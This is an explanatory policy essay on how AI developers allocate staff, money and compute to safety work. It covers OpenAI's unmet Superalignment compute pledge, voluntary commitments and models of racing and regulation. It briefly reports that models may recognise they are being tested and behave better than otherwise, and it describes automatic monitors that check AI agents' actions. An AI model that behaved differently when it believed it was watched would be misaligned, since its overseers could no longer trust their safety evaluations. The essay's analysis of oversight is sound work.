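# Plans for allocating safety effort and compute at AI developers: what they should contain, how they are reviewed and whether they can be enforced

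## What a safety allocation plan is

A safety allocation plan is a written, dated statement of how many staff, how much money and how much computing power an AI developer will give to safety. The plan also covers what each allocation is for, who is responsible for it and how the figures may change. A board paper or a chapter of a company's published safety policy would count if it included all of this, whatever its title.

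A safety allocation plan governs a choice that developers make every day, whether or not they write it down. The same AI chips can answer customers' questions, train a stronger model or run experiments on keeping models from doing harm, but an hour of chip time used for one is unavailable for the others. Engineers measure this processing capacity, usually called compute, in chip-hours or arithmetic operations, while accountants measure it in money, usually including the data centres and electricity. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and compute was its biggest expense.

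### The competing uses of compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides the compute of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) into three uses. The first is running finished models for paying customers. The second is capability research, which aims to make models more capable. Examples include a training run for a model that writes better code and a small experiment on whether a new mix of training text teaches arithmetic faster. The third is safety research, which aims to make present or future models less likely to cause harm. For example, a team might test whether a model behaves worse when it has no reason to think anyone is watching, and then look for a way to train it not to.

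Gan's scheme has no separate category for operating safeguards, the safety measures that use compute while models run. Examples include a filter that blocks a request for a nerve-agent recipe and, on a larger scale, Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. This checking uses chips whether or not anyone learns anything new from it. A company that counts it as safety effort will report a larger share for safety than one that books it as an ordinary running cost.

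Little stops a developer from moving chips between uses. In its share-offering prospectus, public since October 2026, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), whose figures are partly the outlet's own estimates, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of a half-year's compute bill. Training, research and internal use, which presumably include safety research, accounted for at least 66 percent.

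If the pool is fixed, more compute for safety has to come from somewhere. Gan writes the constraint as

x + s + i = 1

where x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. His starting point is 50, 5 and 45 percent. These are assumptions for a model, and no company's accounts stand behind them, but they are good enough to show what a shift costs. Gan also assumes that research speeds up less than proportionally with compute: at any given moment its pace rises with the square root of the compute behind it. Now double the safety share from 5 to 10 percent. If the extra five points come from capability research, its share falls from 50 to 45 percent and its pace drops by about 5 percent (the square root of 0.9 is roughly 0.95). If they come from customers, customers lose a ninth of their compute and capability research carries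 on at full speed. The safety team gets the same chips either way. A plan that gives only the safety share leaves out who pays for it, and the two cases have quite different effects on how soon more powerful models arrive.

### What a company can promise

A developer controls how much staff, money and compute it devotes to safety, but it can't guarantee that these will lower risk. It can hire forty people for a safety team and show the payroll as proof. Whether they make a model less dangerous depends on whether their research succeeds and on how the next model turns out. Anthropic warns investors about its attempts to reduce catastrophic risk that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

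Results are also hard to observe after the fact. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. In a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic called this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Some capabilities may be discovered only after release. So a developer could not guarantee that it would halve the risk or, with present methods, show that it had. It can promise inputs and state the result it is aiming for. For example, OpenAI promised an input in 2023 when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured.

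A company can provide all the staff and compute it promised for safety and still get nothing from them. For example, forty people can spend a year on experiments that teach nobody anything. A plan should therefore state what each amount is for, so that readers can at least ask whether the company did the work.

Compute alone is also a poor measure of safety effort. Anthropic cautions that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The draft prospectus, as The Indian Express summarised it, describes safety research as competing with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. A developer that fixed safety research's share of only one of these could still leave it short of the others.

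### Plan, framework, safety case and budget

Suppose a company has finished one model and is about to train its successor with five times as much compute. Several documents might be relevant to that training run.

A company's budget might list $900 million for a year of chip rental, along with the research division's salaries. An hour on a given chip costs the same whatever runs on it, so the budget wouldn't show how much of the $900 million pays for safety.

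A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections they trigger. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, provides a fill-in-the-blanks example in *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. A company that adopted it would repeat its full round of tests on any model with at least four times the effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better training methods) of the last one tested. The successor model would meet that threshold. If the testers could not rule out that it could help people make a chemical weapon, the company would have to put the matching protections in place, or halt until it had.

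A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system or activity is safe enough. METR's template includes one that the company makes before the training run begins. The company uses test results, transcripts of its models' behavior and scaling laws (regular patterns in how performance rises with compute) to argue that the larger model will not cross a danger threshold before the necessary protections are ready. A third party has to approve the argument.

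In a safety allocation plan, an AI developer would commit compute and staff to safety work. In a hypothetical plan, 8 percent of research compute and forty researchers would go to safety work on the new model from January to June, with a quarter of that compute used for dangerous-capability tests. The head of safety research would be responsible for the plan, and only the chief executive could cut the amounts, after telling the board.

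The framework and the safety case both depend on resources that neither document allocates. METR's template calls for a serious effort to draw out what a model can do, including further training on harmful tasks that a malicious user might attempt, which takes chips and skilled people. A company could publish a demanding framework but assign only a handful of staff to carry it out, and an outsider could not tell from the framework alone. The template comes closest to allocating resources in its terms for a model that can automate AI research. Before using such a model internally, the company must publish a plan to keep alignment techniques (methods for making models act as their developers intend) in step with growing capabilities, but the requirement doesn't specify any amount of staff or compute.

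### What published frameworks contain

Companies' published frameworks have the same gap, judging by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR compared the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and found nine recurring elements.

| Element | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Protections against misuse of released models | 12 |
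| Accountability: internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full effort to draw out capabilities in tests | 7 |

All the policies METR compared include safeguards, and thresholds are common, though Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not use them. None of the nine elements concerns an amount of staff, money or compute. This is good evidence that companies do not normally state such amounts, but weaker evidence that none does, because METR was looking for what the policies share and could have left out a clause that only one company uses. The comparison dates from December 2025 and uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so it does not cover later revisions.

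The frameworks are more useful on procedure. Microsoft commits to discussing improvements every six months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind review their policies at least once a year, and G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, provides for an annual external review. Magic, a smaller developer, has a staff member report to the board each quarter on how far the company has carried out its policy. A company writing an allocation plan could borrow these arrangements nearly unchanged, but it would have to decide for itself how much effort and compute to allocate.

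### The questions a plan answers

A reader should be able to find the answer to each of these in a finished plan:

1. How much will the company give?
2. Of what total?
3. For what work?
4. Over what period?
5. Who decides, and who can overrule the decision?
6. When does the company revise the figures?
7. Who checks that it kept to them?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, went part of the way by proposing compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July. This figure specifies both the amount and the total it is a share of, and the percentage depends heavily on which total is used. For research that AI systems themselves drive, a narrower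 base, Mint puts the safety share in the same week at about 12 percent. As a share of all Anthropic's compute, it would be about 4 percent, assuming that July resembled the months before it and that "AI R&D" covers the same work as the 66 percent in Tom's Hardware's breakdown.

The figure covers only one week of past activity and is not a commitment by Anthropic. The company expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. Outsiders know very little about who decides the allocation, since Anthropic's prospectus does not disclose how the company divides compute among training, research and serving, as Tom's Hardware noted.

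Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measures like these from inside the company. It is uncertain how much they will be free to tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned the speed of research, not the resources for safety. The evaluators could share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A developer might well raise the same objection to publishing a detailed breakdown of its compute. METR did have the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on that material, and a plan could give its evaluators the same right in advance.

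### Why plans have to be tailored

The seven questions apply to any developer, but the sensible answers depend on what the company does. A company that trains its own frontier models decides what goes into them, holds model weights that a thief would want, and creates capabilities that nobody has tested before. Its plan needs to cover research on models that do not exist yet, expensive tests, and security. Compute will be a large part of what this work requires, so a percentage of research compute is a meaningful measure of the company's safety effort.

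A firm that takes another company's model and trains it a little further to summarise patients' medical records needs a different plan. It may do hardly any research in the frontier developer's sense, so 6 percent of its research compute would support almost no safety work. The risks it can reduce are leaked records and wrong summaries, so its effort should go into staff who check outputs and safeguards that run with the product. Headcount and money are better units for measuring that effort. The firm also cannot redo the original model's training, so its plan should record which protections it relies on the supplier for and who will retest the product when the supplier changes the model.

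A company can move from one situation to the other, and METR's template sets out when its safety measures must change. METR wrote the template for developers that train their own models but are well behind the frontier. These developers may rely on tests that need few resources as long as three conditions hold: the model stays below a threshold of general ability, it stays below a set of warning scores in areas such as cyberattack, and nobody has specially trained it on chemical or biological data. If any condition fails, the heavier measures apply at once. The template does not cover firms that adapt other people's models, but the third condition would be easy to apply to them, because a small firm can train someone else's model on biological data without coming near the frontier. The template also requires the responsible team to give the chief executive regular forecasts of when the company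 will reach a threshold. An allocation plan needs the same forecasts, because finding the people and chips for the heavier measures takes time.

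## What happened to OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new research team called Superalignment and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team had four years to work out how to keep superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, acting as people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

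Much of the later argument was about a few sentences further down, in the main text of *Introducing Superalignment*, where the wording is looser. There, OpenAI spreads the compute over four years and gives it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It calls the new team its chief bet in basic research but expects many other teams to contribute. It also says the team's work adds to what the company was already doing about misuse, bias and the safety of current models.

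Accounts of the pledge differed on which compute it covered. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which suggests that chips bought in 2026 would count too. Leike kept to the narrower version in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview three weeks after the announcement, where he spoke of the compute "secured so far". But AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes an earlier post of his, "20% of compute is not a small amount", which gives no cutoff date for the compute.

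### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Days later, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which drew on about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

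According to Kahn, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's share was far below the promised level. Between budget meetings, researchers could apply for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects, but Kahn reports that senior managers routinely rejected the team's applications. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the compute shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas.

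The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its chips. Another source said the problems had been there from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute depended heavily on Sutskever's influence, but if the problems came earlier, even his influence wasn't enough. In either case, the public promise does not seem to have had much effect on the quarterly budget.

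Anonymous sources deserve some caution, though these had an obvious reason to hide their names, because they feared for their jobs or their shares. Two former employees also complained under their own names, though neither gave a percentage. When Leike resigned, he posted that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

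In an April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (quoted in thezvi's newsletter, *OpenAI #16*), four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

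These four people may overlap with Kahn's six, so the two reports may not be independent. But the reports are consistent with each other and with the named witnesses, and OpenAI has not given a different figure in any of its replies. The evidence that the team got far less than a fifth of the 2023 compute is about as strong as it can be without internal records.

### OpenAI's answer

Two months after Kahn's article, five US senators asked Altman in a letter whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it would take, and if not, the actual percentage. The senators described the pledge more loosely than OpenAI had, leaving out "secured to date" and replacing the alignment of superintelligence with AI safety in general.

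Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman posted much the same thing the next day. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* quotes him as committing "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Neither said how much compute OpenAI had delivered.

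OpenAI has a point about who was meant to receive the compute. It wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, and it dedicated the compute in the main text to a problem, not to a department. Kahn's sources spoke only about the Superalignment team. A low share for that team doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, because other teams might have been using compute on the same problem.

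Altman's version is harder to reconcile with the original pledge on what kind of work counts. OpenAI had promised compute for the alignment of superintelligence and had listed the safety of ChatGPT as a separate, existing effort. Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company" would cover both. The fairest reading of the 2023 text is probably that any team could use the compute, but only for aligning superintelligence. It is impossible to tell from public evidence whether OpenAI has kept the promise in this sense, since nobody outside the company knows how much compute the other teams received or what they used it for.

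### How 20 percent can shrink to 0.2

Even with complete records, an auditor would have needed to know what the 20 percent meant. One of Kahn's sources said the team never got a clear metric. The pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year of the pledge, and that its total triples every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700. The growth rate is invented, though AI developers' compute has certainly been growing fast. The table shows how far apart the readings of the pledge are by giving the share of the company's current compute that each would produce.

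| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| 20% of the 2023 compute, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20% of the 2023 compute, spread as 5% a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1% of the 2023 compute for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |

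The most generous reading yields forty times as much compute as the least generous. A newspaper reader in 2023 could easily have assumed the reading in the first row. The words "secured to date" rule that one out but are consistent with the other three. Under the last reading, OpenAI could give safety almost nothing until the summer of 2026 and still be on schedule. The four years end in July 2027, so under that reading nobody could yet say OpenAI had broken its promise.

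The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is a share of the company's compute, whereas Kahn's sources were measuring against the compute of July 2023. If the total tripled steadily over the first year, OpenAI would have had about 250 units by the time it disbanded the team, and 5 units would have been 2 percent of that. So the team's resources in its last months might not have been far below the third row, but they would have been far short of the second, which required 8 percent at that point. Murati's reported remark counts against this charitable interpretation. It is hard to see why an executive would call 5 percent a year unrealistic, and the remark makes more sense if OpenAI's managers had something like the second row in mind. But that is an inference from a private conversation, reported years later.

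The complaint about old chips is also consistent with OpenAI having kept its promise. The hardware that OpenAI owned in July 2023 would have been its older hardware by the following spring, so a team that received the promised fifth of it could still have been working on worse machines than everyone else.

Altman's company-wide version of the pledge becomes easy to satisfy after a couple of years. Anthropic uses about 4 percent of all its compute for safety, on the rough estimate given earlier. If the company in the example gave safety that share every year, safety would get 36 units in the third year, well above the 20 that this version requires (second row).

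Operating safeguards could raise the total further. In August 2026 a second 20 percent figure, unrelated to the pledge, appeared in the news. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, attributes it to new checks on OpenAI's own models. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20 percent is extra compute on top of what the monitored model uses, not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. OpenAI now requires this monitoring in some training and testing of any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. In the fourth year of the example, monitoring a workload of 100 units out of 2,700 would use another 20. If such checks count as "safety efforts across the entire company", OpenAI could meet the figure in the second row for that year through monitoring alone, without doing any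 research on superintelligence.

### The terms that OpenAI left out

The pledge was too vague to check, even though it was more specific than most corporate promises and included a number, a deadline and a purpose.

| Term | In the 2023 announcement | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | Whether chips on order count; whether the unit is hours, operations or money |
| Period | Four years | How much in each year |
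| Recipient | "This effort" in the subheading, many teams in the text | Which team gets what |
| Safety work | Alignment of superintelligence | Where this stops and ordinary product safety starts |
| Reporting | Nothing | What OpenAI would disclose, and when |
| Verifier | Nothing | Who could inspect the records |
| Remedy | Nothing | What would follow from a shortfall |

To get chips, the team needed someone with access to the quarterly budget and the standing to object, and after November 2023 it apparently had no such person. A better definition of the base or the period would have made most of the arithmetic above unnecessary, but it would not have got the team any chips.

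In practice, verification depended on the staff, and OpenAI had made it financially risky for them to speak out. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements under which the company could take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The team no longer existed by the time OpenAI wrote to the senators. In that letter, NDTV reported, the company promised not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual.

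A team named in a pledge can also be dissolved, and it isn't clear who is then entitled to its compute. At a trial in 2026, a former employee named Campbell testified that OpenAI told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving its AGI Readiness Team too, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She left because she saw nowhere else in the company to do the work she wanted. A pledge to "safety efforts across the entire company" formally still applies after such a reorganisation, but no particular manager is left to notice that the compute hasn't arrived.

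The shortfall led some senior researchers to leave OpenAI and brought the company a good deal of bad press. Whether a court could have provided a further remedy depends partly on the law governing promises and advertising.

### The White House commitments

The last of the senators' twelve questions concerned the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and six other companies made to the White House in July 2023, the same month as the Superalignment announcement. The eight commitments covered subjects from testing models before release to protecting them from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on their commitments.

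The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator separately. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, it is hard to say how much a company has to do before it has "protected children".

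The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 percent, but this is inflated because companies that make no such models got the points automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average there as 17 percent in one place and 23 in another, because they list Palantir among the companies with zero in the text but give it full marks in the table of scores.

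OpenAI could still come first in the study a few months after its Superalignment team collapsed, partly because none of the eight commitments requires a particular amount of staff, money or compute. The researchers also excluded press reports and leaks, so nothing in Kahn's article could lower a score, and they gave credit for a constructive step even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. These choices are defensible for comparing sixteen companies fairly, but they mean that a high score is evidence of good documentation and only weak evidence of effort. A zero is also ambiguous, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything.

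One indicator comes close to covering allocation plans. In its text, the White House asks companies to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources, real authority, or both. OpenAI failed, as did Anthropic, Microsoft and eleven others. Only Google and Inflection passed, and the evidence that Wang and colleagues cite for both concerns authority, such as a role in checks before a model's launch, and doesn't include a budget.

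The researchers recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the company's business and publicly verifiable. OpenAI's pledge was reasonably precise and suited to its business, but the public could not verify it. The researchers also suggest that a company publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what it has done. For the Superalignment pledge, that report would have been due in January 2024, four months before the team's leaders resigned. By then, according to Kahn, OpenAI was already turning down the team's requests.

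## Deciding whether to require a plan

OpenAI made its pledge voluntarily and promised no reports on it. A government could instead require every frontier developer to write a safety allocation plan, submit it to an outside reviewer and keep to it. A mild version of this law would leave the amounts to the company. A stricter one would add a compute floor, meaning a minimum share or amount of compute that must go to safety. Even the mild version makes sense only if four things are true:

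1. Developers spend less on safety than would be good for society.
2. Having to write a plan changes what they do.
3. People outside the company can judge the plan.
4. The gain is larger than the cost.

### Why developers might spend too little

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 and cuts the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. An accident would cost the developer 10 and society as a whole 100. The measure is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the developer and 0.05 × 100 = 5 to society. A developer that considers only its own losses will reject the measure, even though the benefit to society is five times the cost. The measure would pay for itself only if an accident cost the developer at least 20.

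The gap in this example arises even though everyone is careful and judges the risk correctly. It affects safety work against accidents that mostly hurt people other than the developer. By contrast, a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers probably pays for itself.

Competition can widen it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The parameter e measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success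 as bad as a disaster.

Assume that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that shaves a sliver ε off its safety raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. In exchange, it accepts a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

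1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a risk of 60 percent. I wouldn't carry these percentages outside the model. The mechanism is more believable: each team would prefer a safer race, but loses ground if it is the only one to slow down.

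*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI means AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental work. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

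Rivalry does not always lead to all-out racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the leading model gets further ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium and they can restrain themselves without government intervention. However, these firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so a risk could be too low to slow them down and still be far too high for everyone else.

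Companies' own documents provide some evidence of competitive pressure. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) cites a footnote in version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. The footnote is evidence about incentives, but it doesn't show the size of any shortfall in safety investment. The claim that developers underinvest rests mainly on theory, though the theory is fairly convincing for catastrophic harms.

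### Whether a written plan changes anything

OpenAI pledged computing power to its Superalignment team in writing, but the team did not receive the promised amount. A rule that only requires developers to write a plan could fail in the same way.

A legal duty might do better because it would bind rivals at the same time. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to a safer, slower approach leads its competitors to slow down too, and they can all end up better off. This gives companies a self-interested reason to support common rules. But a plan that a company can rewrite at will won't convince its competitors, so the law would have to make the company keep to its figures or at least report every departure.

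Plans could become paperwork that companies ignore. Ayobami notes, for example, that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a summary of a model's abilities and limits, despite having promised to report such information publicly. Careful wording is less likely to hide a failure to follow an allocation plan, because the plan specifies amounts. If a company promises to assign forty researchers to safety work from January to June, an auditor can count them in June.

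This reply addresses the concern that plans may be false, but not the concern that they may be useless. A company could truthfully write down what it already intended to spend on safety. The plan wouldn't immediately increase that spending, but it would give the board and staff a figure to defend if someone tried to cut it, which the Superalignment team could have used. There is little evidence from AI on how often such figures change decisions, but there is more from industries where safety planning has been compulsory for decades.

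### Whether outsiders can judge it

An outsider can easily see whether a plan exists and whether its figures add up. An auditor with access to the company's records could also check whether the company kept to those figures. Judging whether the amounts are enough is much harder. As Ayobami points out, developers are better placed than regulators to assess their models and the protections, so a regulator would have to rely on their expertise.

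Even a generous amount may not make a company's models safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, provide a formula that shows how this could happen:

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, A is a constant, and performance grows with the compute spent on it, raised to the power β. θ describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company doubles all its compute while keeping the same safety share. The odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5, but fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5, even though the company has doubled its safety compute and followed its plan exactly.

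There is little evidence on the value of θ. The formula is a good reason to read a plan alongside safety test results rather than judge it by its percentage alone. It is a weaker reason not to require a plan, since inputs are what a company can promise.

A company might also relabel ordinary work as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully can make it both safer and more useful, so a company could call that work safety research without lying. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. It proposes making companies publish the code and results from their required safety compute. A company that hid capability research there would then pay the full price of the chips and help all its competitors.

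Publication could also make safety work less relevant, because researchers might avoid experiments on the newest models to keep the company's methods from leaking. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum so low that companies would do little harm even if they spent all of it on capability research. Auditors could approve exceptions to publication, such as for code that would reveal a model's design. If the law set no minimum, companies would have less reason to relabel capability research as safety work, though they would still have some reason if their figures were published.

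### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

Requiring a plan can be worthwhile even if it usually changes nothing, as long as the plan is cheap to produce and audit. In the opening example, the safety measure costs 1 and is worth 5 to society, a net gain of 4. If writing and auditing a plan costs another 0.4, the requirement breaks even when one plan in ten leads a company to adopt the measure after it would otherwise have refused.

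Whether a requirement is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the measure cuts the chance of an accident by half a percentage point instead of five, it is worth 0.5 to society but still costs 1, so requiring companies to adopt it would do harm. People who agree about incentives can therefore still disagree about the law, because one of them thinks the danger is a tenth as large as the other does.

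Gan's model illustrates the trade-off between customer services and safety for someone who thinks the danger is very large. His scenario covers 18 months of rapid progress with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If customers give up about 2.1 average months of services, and the developer uses the extra safety compute early, the chance falls to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan presents these results as consequences of assumed risks, not as estimates of the real ones. They also describe the effect of moving compute to safety work, and requiring developers to write a plan might not make them move it.

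A fixed plan could go out of date within months, but allowing revisions gives companies a chance to weaken it. Gan's results suggest that a constant rule may be less harmful than it sounds. Among the rules he tested, there was little loss from committing to a constant share before anyone knew how productive safety research would be, as long as the safety work didn't also make models more capable. Such spillover changes the size of that loss, so a plan most needs a revision clause where its safety work overlaps with capability research.

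Companies will also worry that a detailed breakdown of their compute would reveal secrets. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, consider such concerns manageable, partly because leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the general technical facts. They still advise against legally requiring companies to publish their own compute breakdowns, and would limit compulsory publication to information about risk management. An allocation plan contains both kinds of information, so a sensible compromise would be to publish the safety total and the procedures, and give the detailed breakdown to a regulator in confidence.

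The racing models don't give companies a strong reason to keep their plans secret, especially if the plans disclose safety effort and not AI capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ and e at 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own, and a 67 percent risk when they know everything. But the risk is already 67 percent when each team knows only its own capabilities, so publishing everyone's makes no difference. With e at 0.5, publication lowers the risk from 56 percent to 42. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

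Planning would cost smaller firms proportionally more, since five people who write and audit plans are 0.1% of the staff at a company of five thousand but 10% at a company of fifty. The usual solution is a size threshold. Ayobami suggests covering developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and letting regulators decide case by case between 10^24 and 10^26. This exempts most firms, but a small developer just above the threshold would still have to pay for planning.

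Fudenberg and Koh report a related fear among critics that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents. The racing models complicate this objection, because in most of their scenarios having fewer competitors reduces the danger. That would still be a poor reason to use paperwork to keep new companies out. Fist and colleagues warn against rules that concentrate power in a few companies, a harm the racing models leave out.

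### How other instruments compare

An allocation plan is one way to close the gap between what safety is worth to a developer and what it is worth to society. The alternatives differ in what they require of enforcers.

| Instrument | What the government sets | What outsiders have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation plan | A duty to state amounts and keep to them | Whether the amounts are real and sensible |
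| Compute floor | A minimum for safety | Which work counts as safety |
| Liability | Who pays after an accident | Who caused the harm, and how large it was |
| Required safety case | A duty to justify a step in advance | Whether the argument is sound |
| Risk ceiling | The highest risk a company may run | The company's total risk |
| Subsidised compute | A lower price for chips | Which developers should get it |

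Liability is the most direct remedy for the problem in the opening example. If the developer had to pay the full 100 after an accident, the measure would be worth 5 to it, and it would adopt the measure without anyone inspecting a plan. But a developer with assets of only 15 can't lose more than 15, so the measure is worth at most 0.75 to it and it still refuses. The AI Futures Project argues that existential risk has to be assessed in advance because a single failure could be irreversible. Liability is limited for the same reason, since a lawsuit comes only after the accident.

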